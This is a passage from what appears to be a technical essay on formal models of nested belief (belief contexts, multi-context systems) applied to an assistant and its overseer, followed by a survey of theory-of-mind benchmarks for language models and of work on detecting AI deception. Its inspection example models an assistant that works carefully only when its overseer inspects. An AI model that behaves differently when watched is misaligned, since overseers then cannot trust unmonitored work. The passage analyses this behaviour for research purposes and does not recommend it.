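| ε | The facts | Gone | Someone deleted it |
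| A | A's beliefs | Gone | A saw the deletion |
| O | O's beliefs | Intact | O has had no news |
| AO | What A thinks O believes | Intact | A knows that O did not see the deletion |
| OA | What O thinks A believes | Intact | O assumes that A has had no news either |
| AOA | What A thinks O thinks A believes | Intact | A knows that O has no reason to think A saw anything |
| OAO | What O thinks A thinks O believes | Intact | O assumes that A knows O's view |

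The log is intact in every chain that contains O, however long, so a single rule could fill in all the deeper contexts. The two-world Kripke model of the story works for the same reason. World 1 covers ε and A, and world 2 covers everything else.

### What A expects O to do

Suppose that the auditor now emails both A and O to ask for the log. A can work out how O will respond:

1. A: O believed this morning that the log was intact.
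2. A: O has seen and heard nothing to the contrary since.
3. A: Bel(O, ⌜¬d⌝), from 1 and 2 by inertia.
4. AO: ¬d, from 3 by reflection down.
5. AO: the auditor wants the log, because the email went to O too.
6. AO: if the auditor wants the log and it is intact, O can deliver it.
7. AO: O can deliver the log, from 4, 5 and 6.
8. A: O believes that O can deliver the log, from 7 by reflection up.
9. A: if O believes this, O will promise the log to the auditor.
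10. A: O will promise the log, from 8 and 9.
11. A: O cannot deliver the log, because it is gone.
12. A: O will make a promise that O cannot keep, from 10 and 11.

Lines 7 and 11 contradict each other, but they belong to different contexts. Lines 2 and 9 are the weak points. Line 2 is false if a colleague has phoned, and line 9 is a generalisation about O's conduct that cannot be derived from any logic of belief.

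This prediction needs only depth two. The third level matters when A considers saying nothing. Suppose AO contains "if A believed the log was gone, A would tell me" and "A has told me nothing". It follows in AO that A does not believe the log is gone. A can therefore foresee that O will take A's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Adding a user

With n agents, there are n(n − 1)^(k−1) chains of length k, because any agent can come first and each later position excludes only the agent just before it. Two agents add two contexts at every depth. Three agents add 3, 6 and 12 contexts at depths 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 22 including ε.

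The third agent, U, is the user who deleted the log. U wanted to free up space and posted a note about the deletion in a channel that O never reads. A has seen the note and knows that U expects O to have seen it too. In AO the log is still intact, but in AUO, which holds what A thinks U thinks O believes, it has been deleted.

A can now predict that U will not warn O, since U thinks O already knows. O will not ask, because O has no reason to suspect anything. A is the only one of the three who knows that someone has to tell O. Without AUO, A might have relied on U to warn O.

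Only seven of the 22 contexts belong to A's picture of the situation: A, AO, AU, AOA, AOU, AUA and AUO. The other fifteen let a designer compare that picture with the facts and with what O and U actually think.

### Choosing the depth

The premises and the question determine how deep a model has to go. If the two reflection rules are the only bridge rules, a proof needs no context deeper than the most deeply nested belief in its premises or conclusion. This follows from the match with the modal logic K, where the truth of a formula with k nested operators depends only on worlds reachable in k steps or fewer.

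Suppose O finds out about the deletion and A says, "I thought you knew." The excuse is about what A thought O believed, so O needs OA and OAO to assess it. To predict whether O will accept the excuse, A needs AOAO, a depth-four context that is not among the original seven.

Adding depth for every agent would be wasteful. An assistant, one overseer and fifty users make 52 agents, and nesting their beliefs to depth three gives 137,957 contexts. Most of these would contain nothing specific, because few users have any opinion about what another user thinks of a third. A program can instead create a context only when it has something to put in it, and use the common-belief context for everything else.

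A missing context is a risk because nothing signals that it is missing. A model without AUO is still consistent, so no contradiction shows that something is wrong. But without that context, A has no reason to wonder why U has not spoken to O.

### Five test sentences

The first sentence to test is "A believes that O believes the log is intact," which is line 3 of the derivation as expressed in ε. To show that it is consistent, we give each context one local model, as in the table of seven contexts, and make each Bel sentence true exactly when its content is true in the context one level deeper.

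Expressing "A believes that O has some false belief" also requires a truth predicate for AO's sentences. This is safe if the hierarchy stops at depth three, because the innermost contexts have no truth predicate and so the hierarchy has a bottom, unlike an unlimited chain. A's context might have two local models, with O wrong about the backup in one and about the date of the audit in the other. "O has some false belief" is true in both, although A cannot tell which belief is false.

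The sentence "A believes that everything O believes about A is true" requires A to compare O's beliefs about A with A's own. The model therefore needs the context AA after all, and a limit on the level of the beliefs the sentence covers. In the log story, A thinks O believes that A believes the log is intact. If A also trusted everything O believes about A, A would conclude that it believes the log is intact, when it believes the opposite. A can resolve this ordinary conflict with the evidence by trusting O less. Without the limit on levels, the sentence could also become paradoxical, depending on what else O believes.

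Suppose "this very sentence" in "A believes that O does not believe this very sentence" refers to the part after "that". For the whole sentence to be true, A must believe a diagonal sentence D, equivalent to ¬Bel(O, ⌜D⌝). The layered languages of the seven contexts cannot express D. In a shared language with operations for editing its own sentences, A can consistently believe D if the system has only the reflection rules, but adding the rules for KD45 makes the system inconsistent whatever A believes.

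The last sentence, "O believes whatever A believes", belongs in ε, which can name the sentences of both agents. It can also be written as a bridge rule from A: φ to O: φ. Both versions work only if A and O share a vocabulary, but O's context cannot express a belief about "file 7". In the log story, the rule would add "gone" to O's context, which already contains "intact".

The rule causes a further problem if it also covers A's beliefs about O. Suppose A believes that the log is gone and that O does not believe it is gone. O would then have to believe both things too, which is impossible in KD45. So if O shared all of A's beliefs, A could never consistently believe that O had missed something.

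| Sentence | Bare belief operator | Layered contexts | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believes O believes the log is intact | Yes | Yes | Yes, and true in the story |
| A believes O has some false belief | No | Yes, with a truth predicate for O's sentences | Yes, and true in the story |
| A believes all O's beliefs about A are true | One instance at a time | Yes, up to a fixed level and with AA added | Yes, but not with the facts of the story |
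| A believes O does not believe this very sentence | No | No | In a shared language, yes with the reflection rules alone and no with the rules for KD45 |
| O believes whatever A believes | One instance at a time | Yes, in the vocabulary they share | Yes, but not with the facts of the story |

An assistant could probably manage without the fourth sentence. The limits on the third are more troublesome, because an assistant may have good reason to trust its overseer's judgement of it without knowing how deeply nested the overseer's beliefs are.

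### Bridge rules with "not"

Line 2 of the derivation, that O has heard nothing to the contrary, relies on a lack of information. The reflection rules can carry a sentence from one context to another, but they cannot respond to its absence. Brewka and Eiter (2007), in *Equilibria in Heterogeneous Nonmonotonic Multi-Context Systems*, proposed a framework that can. "Nonmonotonic" means that new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. The framework has these parts:

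- A logic specifies the possible knowledge bases, the possible belief sets, and a function ACC that gives the acceptable belief sets for each knowledge base. There may be one, several or none.
- A context Cᵢ has a logic, a knowledge base kbᵢ and a set of bridge rules.
- A bridge rule such as (k: s) ← (c₁: p), not (c₂: q) adds s to context k if p is in the belief set of c₁ and q is not in the belief set of c₂.
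- A belief state S chooses one belief set Sᵢ for each context.
- An equilibrium is a belief state in which every Sᵢ is in ACCᵢ(kbᵢ ∪ Hᵢ), where Hᵢ contains whatever the applicable bridge rules add to context i.

In an equilibrium, each context's beliefs include everything the bridge rules add to it, given the beliefs of all the other contexts. As with ist, "not (O: d)" is weaker than (O: ¬d).

The inertia principle can now be written as a bridge rule. The rule adds ¬d to AO if A's context contains "O believed this morning that the log was intact" and does not contain "someone has told O". The system has one equilibrium, in which AO contains ¬d, meaning that the log is intact. If A learns that someone has told O by phone, the rule no longer applies and AO no longer contains ¬d.

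Bridge rules in this framework apply only to completed belief sets, not to temporary assumptions, so the restriction on reflection up is unnecessary. But the third wise man could not assume that his spot was black and reason from that assumption within other people's contexts. He would have to compare possible equilibria for the two colours.

Contexts can also represent what agents do. Bikakis and Caire (2020), in *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation*, model each agent as a context and use bridge rules to represent how agents depend on one another to reach their goals. Each equilibrium then represents a different coalition.

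### A loop with no equilibrium

Suppose that O sometimes inspects A's work and that each can see what the other has decided. They follow these rules:

- r₁: (A: careful) ← (O: inspect). A works carefully if O inspects.
- r₂: (O: inspect) ← not (A: careful). O inspects unless A works carefully.

Both knowledge bases are empty, and each context accepts exactly what its applicable rules add. None of the four possible belief states is an equilibrium:

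- If A is careful and O inspects, O has no reason to inspect.
- If A is careful and O does not inspect, A has no reason to be careful.
- If A is not careful and O inspects, r₁ requires A to be careful.
- If A is not careful and O does not inspect, r₂ requires O to inspect.

*Managed Multi-Context Systems* (Brewka, Eiter and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with the same structure. A pharmaceutical company's database records that water is ineffective against a certain bacterium, unless a separate reasoning program lists this fact. The program copies the fact from the database. If the program lists the fact, the database does not add it, and the program has nothing to copy. If the program does not list it, the database adds it and the program copies it after all.

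The loop also affects contexts outside it, because an equilibrium must cover every context at once. If the inspection rules are part of the same system as the log story, A can no longer draw any conclusion about the log. Eiter and Weinzierl (2017), in *Preference-Based Inconsistency Management in Multi-Context Systems*, describe the same effect in a hospital. One patient needs insulin but is allergic to animal insulin, the only kind her insurer will pay for. The treatment and billing systems then have no joint equilibrium, so the hospital cannot soundly infer a treatment for any patient.

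### A loop with two equilibria

Now suppose that A and O each believe the backup is complete if the other does, and that neither has checked. There are two equilibria, one where both believe it and one where neither does. In the first, each agent's only evidence is the other's belief.

Grounded equilibria exclude this kind of support because every belief in them must be derived starting from the knowledge bases. Bikakis and Caire explain that a system without "not" has only one grounded equilibrium, which contains as few beliefs as possible. In this model's grounded equilibrium, neither agent believes that the backup is complete.

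Beliefs that support each other are not always a mistake, though. If A files its reports in a folder because O looks there, and O looks there because A files them there, the arrangement works without any other support. The two copies of DupocBot also cooperate because of each other, and in their case Löb's theorem selects the cooperative outcome.

Loops with "not" can have two equilibria as well. Suppose A will warn the auditor unless O does, and O will warn the auditor unless A does. In one equilibrium only A warns the auditor, and in the other only O does. If the agents plan separately, they may pick different equilibria, and then either both warn the auditor or neither does.

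In these simple examples, a loop with one "not" has no equilibrium, while a loop with zero or two has two equilibria. Brewka and colleagues point out that counting the "not"s does not work in general, because a context may also use nonmonotonic reasoning internally.

### Why these loops are not paradoxes

The inspection rules resemble the liar paradox because together they make A careful exactly if A is not careful. The backup loop resembles "This sentence is true", which can consistently be either true or false. But neither loop contains a sentence about itself. We can describe the inspection rules in an ordinary, consistent theory and prove that they have no equilibrium, just as we can prove in algebra that x = 1 − x has no whole-number solution.

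Montague's contradiction follows from general principles about knowledge, so no change in the facts about A and O would remove it. The inspection loop depends on two policies, and changing either would end it. Even if neither changes, a real assistant and a real overseer will still act in some way at every moment. The lack of an equilibrium means only that they cannot both follow their policies and settle into stable behavior.

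### Changing a rule

*Finding Explanations of Inconsistency in Multi-Context Systems* (Eiter, Fink and colleagues, 2012) looks for repairs in the bridge rules, not in the contexts' own data, because independent organisations may run the contexts and refuse to change them. The same approach suits an assistant, which cannot edit its overseer's mind but can revise its rules for drawing conclusions about the overseer.

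A diagnosis is a pair of sets of bridge rules. Deleting the rules in the first set and applying those in the second unconditionally gives the system an equilibrium. Two sets are necessary because, as *Advancing Multi-Context Systems by Inconsistency Management* (2011) notes, a nonmonotonic system can fail because a rule applies when it should not or because it does not apply when it should. The inspection loop has four minimal diagnoses:

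| Repair | What A does | What O does |
|---|---|---|
| Delete r₁ | Not careful | Inspects |
| Delete r₂ | Not careful | Does not inspect |
| Apply r₁ unconditionally | Careful | Does not inspect |
| Apply r₂ unconditionally | Careful | Inspects |

Each of the four belief states thus results from one repair, and each repair changes a single rule. Logic gives no reason to choose between the repairs, but O would have strong preferences among them. However, O controls only r₂. The third repair produces careful work without O having to inspect it, but it depends entirely on A.

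Eiter and Weinzierl argue that automatic repair can be dangerous. The hospital's system regains an equilibrium if it ignores the patient's illness, ignores her allergy, or does not report the drug to the billing system. The first leaves her untreated, the second causes an allergic reaction, and the third may only cost the hospital money. Large systems can have exponentially many diagnoses, so Eiter and Weinzierl let users state preferences that narrow the list before a person makes the final choice.

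Another option is to keep the failure from spreading. Mu, Wang and Wen (2018), in *Preferential Multi-Context Systems*, rank the contexts and let information flow only within a rank or from a higher rank to a lower one. If the log story is in the first rank and the inspection decisions are in separate contexts in the second, the first rank keeps its equilibrium, so A can still predict O's promise to the auditor. The inspection loop remains unsolved because A's and O's decisions depend on each other and must therefore share a rank.

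### Managing each context

In the managed systems defined by Brewka and colleagues, bridge rules can delete or revise information in a context as well as add it, and each context has a manager that carries out these operations. When a colleague phones O about the log, an ordinary bridge rule would add "gone" to a context that already contains "intact", whereas a manager can replace the old belief.

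But managers cannot repair the inspection loop. Each context in it can already accept any information the bridge rules pass to it, and the problem is the rules' combined effect. Brewka and colleagues prove that, when every context can always reach some acceptable belief set, only cycles of bridge rules can leave a system without an equilibrium. A designer can therefore guarantee an equilibrium in such a system by checking that no chain of bridge rules leads from a context back to itself.

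Belief contexts fail this test because reflection down and reflection up form a cycle between A and AO. Those two rules are harmless by themselves, since neither contains "not". But if the designer adds a closure rule that infers "O does not believe φ" from the absence of φ in AO, the cycle may contain a "not", and the designer has to check directly whether an equilibrium exists. This check can be NP-complete even if reasoning in each context takes polynomial time.

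### Adding time

The inspection rules conflict because both must hold at the same moment. *On Minimal Change in Evolving Multi-Context Systems (Preliminary Report)* (Gonçalves, Knorr and Leite, 2015) describes systems in which a bridge rule marked "next" takes effect one step later. Such effects persist, so A and O each need a stopping rule as well as a starting rule. Without the stopping rules, O would begin to inspect, A would become careful, and both would continue forever.

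With both kinds of rule, A is careful at the next step exactly if O inspects now, and O inspects at the next step exactly if A is not careful now. The result is a cycle of four states:

1. A is not careful, and O does not inspect.
2. A is not careful, and O inspects.
3. A is careful, and O inspects.
4. A is careful, and O does not inspect.

The next state is the same as the first. Each step now has an equilibrium, but a quarter of the time A does careless work that goes uninspected.

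The delays matter more than the original rules imply. If only A is slow to react, the system alternates between states 2 and 4, and O inspects whenever A is careless. If only O is slow, the system alternates between states 1 and 3, and half the time A is careless without an inspection.

If each agent believes the backup is complete because the other does, the passage of time does not end the circularity. If both believe it at the start, both keep believing it. If only A believes it at first, only O believes it at the next step, then only A again, and so on.

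Brewka, Ellmauthaler and Pührer (2015), in *Multi-Context Systems for Reactive Reasoning in Dynamic Environments*, describe a clock with the rule "If the time is t, replace it with t + 1." Applying the rule removes its premise, so there is no equilibrium. A rule that advances the clock at each step avoids the problem.

They also use time stamps to make beliefs persist. A sentence holds at time T + 1 if it held at T and its negation does not hold at T + 1, which is the inertia principle with explicit times. Time stamps do not guarantee an equilibrium at every step. In *Inconsistency Management in Reactive Multi-context Systems*, Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues treat a system as inconsistent if it has no complete sequence of equilibria.

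### Using probabilities

Suppose A works carefully with probability a and O inspects with probability o. If A is as likely to work carefully as O is to inspect, then a = o. If O is as likely to inspect as A is to be careless, then o = 1 − a. Together, these equations make both probabilities one half. More generally, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution whenever each probability depends continuously on the others.

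The existence of a solution depends on continuity. If A is careful only when an inspection is at least 50% likely, and O inspects only when care is less than 50% likely, there is again no solution. The agents have to respond gradually or be willing to randomise.

The probabilities also change what the rules mean, since A now responds to the chance of an inspection instead of the inspection itself. If A and O decide independently, the probability that A is careless and O does not inspect is one quarter, the same proportion as in the four-step cycle. The backup loop becomes less determinate, because every shared probability from 0 to 1 is a solution when each agent matches the other's confidence.

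Bikakis and Caire also attach numbers between 0 and 1 to bridge rules, but theirs are degrees of certainty from possibility theory. In such a system, "not" depends on whether a sentence is provable at all, so the inspection loop would still have no equilibrium.

All these repairs assume that someone can examine both contexts. Cabalar, Costantini and colleagues (2021) write in *Multi-Context Systems* that the available algorithms for computing equilibria work in practice only when the contexts' contents are openly accessible, and that designers often just assume an equilibrium exists. A has no such access to O's context. It can look for an equilibrium between its own context and AO, but if AO is wrong about when O inspects, A may expect a stable arrangement when the real one keeps cycling without settling.

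## How well language models track nested beliefs, with and without explicit records

The contexts in the overseer model were right because we filled them in by hand. An assistant built on a language model has to work out from emails, logs and conversations who saw what, and what each person thinks the others saw. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind. Researchers test language models for it with stories like the Sally-Anne task and questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" They usually rate a question's difficulty by how many times the word "thinks" appears.

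*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that counting layers of belief can mislead. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all see the cake move for the last time, and each knows that the others saw it. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers of belief, but anyone who knows where the cake went can answer it.

### Counting events

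You and colleagues count events instead. They split the chain in a question into its prefixes, so that A, O, A gives "A", "A, O" and "A, O, A". For each prefix, they find the latest event that determines the belief. The number of distinct events is the question's effective order.

Suppose that a log file can be in one of three folders:

- In the morning, A and O look at the file together in folder 1.
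- At noon, O moves it to folder 2. A watches, but O does not know this.
- In the evening, A moves it to folder 3 while O is away.

Where does A think O thinks A thinks the file is?

| Prefix | Event that settles it | Folder |
|---|---|---|
| A | The evening move | 3 |
| A, O | The noon move, which A watched | 2 |
| A, O, A | The morning, because O does not know that A saw anything later | 1 |

Three events determine the three layers, so the effective order is three. If A and O had watched the noon move together, that one event would determine the last two layers, and the effective order would be two.

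By this measure, the story of the deleted log is simpler than its seven contexts suggest. If A and O last looked at the log together, the deletion determines what A believes, and that last look determines every longer chain of beliefs that starts with A. The effective order is never more than two, however many layers the question has.

### An audit of existing tests

You and colleagues applied this measure to the most deeply nested questions in three published benchmarks:

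| Benchmark | Layers of belief | Questions | Mean effective order | Questions with one event per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four distinct events, and 89 need no more than two. In just over half of the layers that share an event, the added person saw the same event as the others. In a third, people saw different things, but nothing relevant changed in between. In the rest, a single statement in the story settled several layers.

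A model can score well on the Hi-ToM benchmark without following the whole chain of beliefs. In 85% of its fourth-order questions, the correct answer is the same as either the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

### HopToM

To remove these shortcuts, You and colleagues built a new benchmark, HopToM, by choosing the events and questions before writing the stories. They designed ten basic plots, which include secret observation, deception, misperception and late news, and wrote ten variants of each. Every variant exists as a narrative and as a dialogue, for a total of 200 texts. Each text has five certified questions, one for each order from one to five, in which every layer depends on a different event. It also has four control questions that allow a shortcut. The models had to answer without a list of options.

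The table shows how accurately four language models answered the certified questions without extended reasoning. The last row comes from a small study with people.

| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Average of four models | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
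| Human participants | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

The small rise at fifth order may come from how the questions are built. As in the folder example, the events run backwards in time from the outermost belief to the innermost, so the deepest belief dates from early in the story. A model that simply names an early location will sometimes be right.

The human results do not show that language models are better than people at tracking nested beliefs. Twenty people from a Chinese online panel read three stories and answered 27 questions. They could not reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the text in their input. There were 60 human answers at each order, so 6.7% is four correct answers. The shortcuts did help people, who got 41.7% of the fourth-order controls right.

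The answer format also strongly affects one model's score. On the narratives, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% over certified and control questions when it had to write its own answer, but 92.4% when it could choose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol hardly changed, scoring 55.4% and 58.3%. You and colleagues prefer open answers because options supply cues and allow elimination. But the wrong options can include the answers to shorter versions of the question, so elimination alone may not explain a gain of 58 points. The open format probably understates what Claude Opus 5.5 can track.

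Extended reasoning helps all the models. With it, direct answers averaged 60.5% accuracy at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth, so the 20% figure applies to answers given without extended reasoning.

When two smaller models with public weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, answered quickly, many of their wrong answers were correct for a shorter version of the question. For example, a model asked about AOA might answer for AO. At fourth order, these made up 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's. To find out which evidence the models used, You and colleagues hid one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model was right, hiding the paragraph that settled the full chain made its answer more than 100,000 times less likely. When it answered a shorter question, hiding that paragraph made almost no difference, and hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter question usually had the largest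 effect.

### A program that follows the chain

You and colleagues also propose a method, HopTrace, in which the language model reads the story and an ordinary program answers the questions. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the story once and writes a list of records in order of time. Each record contains a value, such as "folder 2", who had access to it, who knew about whose access, and whose own belief changed.
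2. For each prefix of the question's chain, the program searches the records from latest to earliest until it finds one that covers the prefix.
3. The program returns the value in the record for the full chain, along with the records it found for the shorter prefixes.

In the folder example, the noon record contains "A watches O". It covers the prefix A, O but not A, O, A, because nothing in it lets O see A. The program therefore moves on to the morning record, where A and O share their access, and answers "folder 1".

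The program searches the whole list again for each prefix, because a person's latest belief may not be the one that someone else attributes to them. If O had moved the file again in the afternoon while A was away, O's belief would date from the afternoon, but A's belief about O's belief would still date from noon.

On the 500 certified questions about narratives, HopTrace averaged 76.6%. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 55.2%, and two published methods that call the model many times gave 55.3% and 54.9%. HopTrace scored 70.3% on fourth-order questions, against 48.3% for the best alternative, and 81.0% on fifth-order questions, against 42.5%. It used one call and about 4,200 tokens per story, while the two multi-call methods used about 86,000 and 165,000 tokens. When the models could reason at length before writing the records, HopTrace reached 83.2% on fourth-order questions and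 85.8% on fifth-order questions.

The gain is missing at second order, where an overseer's assistant would need it most often. HopTrace averaged 67.0% there, and TimeToM, one of the published methods, scored 67.5%. A, for example, needed only second-order beliefs to predict that O would promise the log to the auditor.

You and colleagues tested each part of the method by changing it:

- Replacing the ordered structure of who saw whom with a plain list of people cost 23.5 percentage points.
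- Following individual people's beliefs back in time, instead of searching for each prefix separately, cost 39.9 points.
- Letting the language model apply the rules instead of the program cost 20.4 points on average. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 lost little, but the other two models fell to about 30%.

They also gave the program correct records for the 90 questions about the basic plots, and accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%. The remaining errors on these questions therefore arise when the model turns text into records. You and colleagues certified the questions with the same rule that the program applies, so the perfect score shows that the program carries out the rule correctly, but not that the rule captures every way in which people form beliefs about each other. Across all the questions, HopTrace raised Gemma's accuracy from 33.2% to 67.7%, but Qwen3's only from 25.3% to 38.7%, because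 Qwen3's records often left out who was watching whom.

### How the records compare with belief contexts

Much of the information in You et al.'s records has a counterpart in belief contexts, although they do not use context logic and mention epistemic logic only as related work.

| Records | Belief contexts |
|---|---|
| The chain A, O, A in a question | The context AOA |
| A and O see something together | The same sentence in every chain of A and O |
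| A secretly watches O | A sentence in A, O and AO, but not in OA |
| People wrongly think that O saw something | A sentence in their contexts for O, but not in O itself |
| A value lasts until a later record replaces it | The inertia principle |
| Exactly one value for each chain | Several local models if an agent is undecided |
| No counterpart | Inference within a context |
| No counterpart | Reflection rules and other bridge rules |

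In the fourth row, the user deleted the log and wrongly assumed that O had read the note about it. HopTrace could represent that mistake and work out that AUO differs from AO.

HopTrace could not go on to predict what anyone would do, because its records contain only the values of particular variables, such as where a file is. Such predictions also need general rules, like those A applied inside AO to make a prediction about the auditor. HopTrace could not solve the three wise men puzzle either, because the puzzle requires reasoning from a supposition.

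The records also cannot leave a question open, because their starting values guarantee an answer for every chain. A therefore always has a definite view of what O believes. Buvač and Mason's logic had a similar fault. You and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out uncertainty, degrees of trust and beliefs that people infer from indirect clues. A real assistant would often be unsure what O believes, for example when it knows only that a colleague may have phoned O.

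SymbolicToM (Sclar and colleagues, 2023), an older method, stores something closer to belief contexts. It keeps a separate graph of beliefs for each chain of characters, such as Bob's beliefs and what Bob thinks Alice believes. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it worked for questions up to third order, but that its memory needs grow exponentially with the order. The number of chains also grows exponentially. When the graphs change, they can also lose earlier beliefs. HopTrace avoids both problems because it stores the events and works out a chain only when a question requires it.

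The history matters because A's inference about O began with what O believed that morning. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested six older or smaller models on conversations in which someone changes their mind. The models were good at identifying the person's current belief but much worse at recalling the earlier one, which a written record would still contain.

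### Building one perspective inside another

The less accurate of the two published methods on HopToM, RecToM, comes from Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*. It is the closest of these methods to entering a context and then entering another one from there. To find out what A thinks O believes, it takes these steps:

1. The language model turns the story into a sequence of events, and a program works out the state of the world after each one.
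2. The model removes whatever A could not observe. The gaps keep A's previous belief, unless something A did observe changes it.
3. The model repeats this for O, but starts from A's version of events instead of the true one.
4. The model reads the answer off the final state, as if it were a question about the real world.

Lei and colleagues argue that beliefs built in this way satisfy KD45, the usual logic of belief. The main step of their proof is that building A's perspective from A's own perspective changes nothing, which gives both positive and negative introspection. But they also use a closed-world assumption, which counts anything not in the final state as false, so their agents are never undecided about a fact, even though KD45 allows ignorance.

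On 400 questions from Hi-ToM, RecToM scored 100% with GPT-5.4 and with Qwen3.5, and at least 98.5% with two other models. The best competing method with each model scored between 83.75% and 92.25%. Keeping an explicit state after each event accounted for up to 11 points. RecToM used about 6,600 tokens per question with GPT-5.4, compared with 600 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

In tests by You and colleagues, RecToM averaged 45.0% on HopToM's fourth-order questions, which fits their argument that Hi-ToM is too easy. But they also got much lower scores than Lei and colleagues on Hi-ToM itself. With Gemini 3 Flash, RecToM scored 67.5% in You and colleagues' test and 98.5% in Lei and colleagues' test.

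The adapted prompts, the choice of questions and the answer key may each account for some of this gap. Hi-ToM includes every question twice, and for 138 of its 600 questions the two copies have different official answers, so a perfect score depends partly on which copies a test includes. The size of HopTrace's lead over RecToM is uncertain until someone repeats both tests under the same conditions.

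### Checking each step with epistemic logic

*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses dynamic epistemic logic, which adds events to the Kripke models of belief. An event model resembles a Kripke model, but its arrows connect events that an agent might think happened. The logic combines the two models by pairing each world with each event that could happen there. An agent's arrow leads from one pair to another if the agent has an arrow from the first world to the second and from the first event to the second.

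In the deleted-log example, there is at first one world, where the log is intact. There are two possible events, "someone deletes the log" and "nothing happens". A can tell them apart, but whichever occurs, O thinks nothing happened. Pairing the initial world with each event gives two worlds, one with the log gone and one with it intact. The arrows between them match those in the two-world model that we previously had to write by hand.

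Wu and colleagues wrote a program that does this for every sentence of a story, and used it to train a verifier:

1. They generated 20,000 questions with the script behind Hi-ToM.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, answered them step by step, with a mixture of right and wrong steps.
3. The program calculated the correct belief after each step and marked the model's step as right or wrong.
4. An eight-billion-parameter model learned to predict these marks.

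When a small language model later answers a question, it writes up to 1,024 separate solutions. The verifier scores their steps, and the answer with the highest total score is chosen. On Hi-ToM questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama3.2-3B from 47.4% to 81.0% and that of Qwen3-4B from 75.1% to 84.5%. Choosing the most common answer did not help, so the verifier's scores contributed to the gains.

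However, the training and test questions came from the same generator, and the audit found that few of Hi-ToM's questions need several events. Wu and colleagues also report the best of four ways to combine the step scores for each question, which would exaggerate the gains if they used the correct answers to choose. On false-belief stories written by people, most models had smaller average gains. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 84.8% to 88.8%.

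The logic also has a smaller role than the name suggests. It produces the training labels but doesn't check the answers afterwards. The verifier is a language model and can be wrong, whereas HopTrace's program makes no mistakes if the records are correct.

### Puzzles without a familiar formula

All these stories test beliefs that people form after they see or hear something. The three wise men needed a different skill, drawing conclusions from each other's ignorance. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested this skill with a puzzle about ten agents. The agents hear that at least a certain number of them have some property, then say in repeated rounds whether they know their own status. The model plays one of the agents in the first round where the correct answer is "Yes" or "No".

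In the standard version, everyone sees everyone else. If k agents have the property and the announcement was "at least q", those k agents know their status in round k − q + 1, and the others know one round later. For example, if three agents have white spots and the announcement was "at least one", those three know in round three. A model can use this formula to get the right answer without reasoning about beliefs. In the asymmetric version, each agent sees a random selection of the others, and no such formula works, so a program finds the correct answer by listing all the possible worlds and removing those that each round of answers rules out.

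Gabay and colleagues also varied the stories, using three classics, including the wise men, and four new ones, such as one about gymnasts who know which of the others have reached an Olympic final. The table uses their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses "Yes" or "No" cases or gives either answer wrongly.

| Model | Classic, standard | New, standard | Classic, asymmetric | New, asymmetric |
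|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

New stories made little difference as long as the formula still applied, so the models had not just memorised the classic puzzles. When the formula no longer applied, all four models did badly. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models match a problem to a familiar pattern more than they reason about knowledge. But the asymmetric puzzles also take more work, so we can't tell from the drop alone whether the models lacked the right method or failed to carry it out.

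The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, which may have made the task harder for some models. A model that reasons in its visible answer would have had to answer before doing any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% on the standard muddy-children puzzle, about as well as a coin toss, and Gabay and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. The four models in the table are no longer the strongest available.

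### Does the assistant have beliefs of its own?

The beliefs discussed so far belong to characters in a story. The overseer model also has a context for what A itself believes, and AI developers want to know what goes in it. For example, a lie is a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief, so identifying a lie by A requires knowing what A believes.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt a practical view of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. This works well in everyday use. For example, a programmer who says that a model "thinks" the project uses a different tool can often fix the problem by correcting the prompt.

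It works less well for finding out what a model believes across different conversations. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They suggest that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. When Gemini was given fictional roles using prompts from MASK, an honesty test, asking it to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself correctly.

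Suppose A tells one user that the log is gone and, under a different system prompt, tells another that it is intact. A may be lying to the second user, playing a role, or acting on a belief that the new prompt produced, and its words would be the same in each case.

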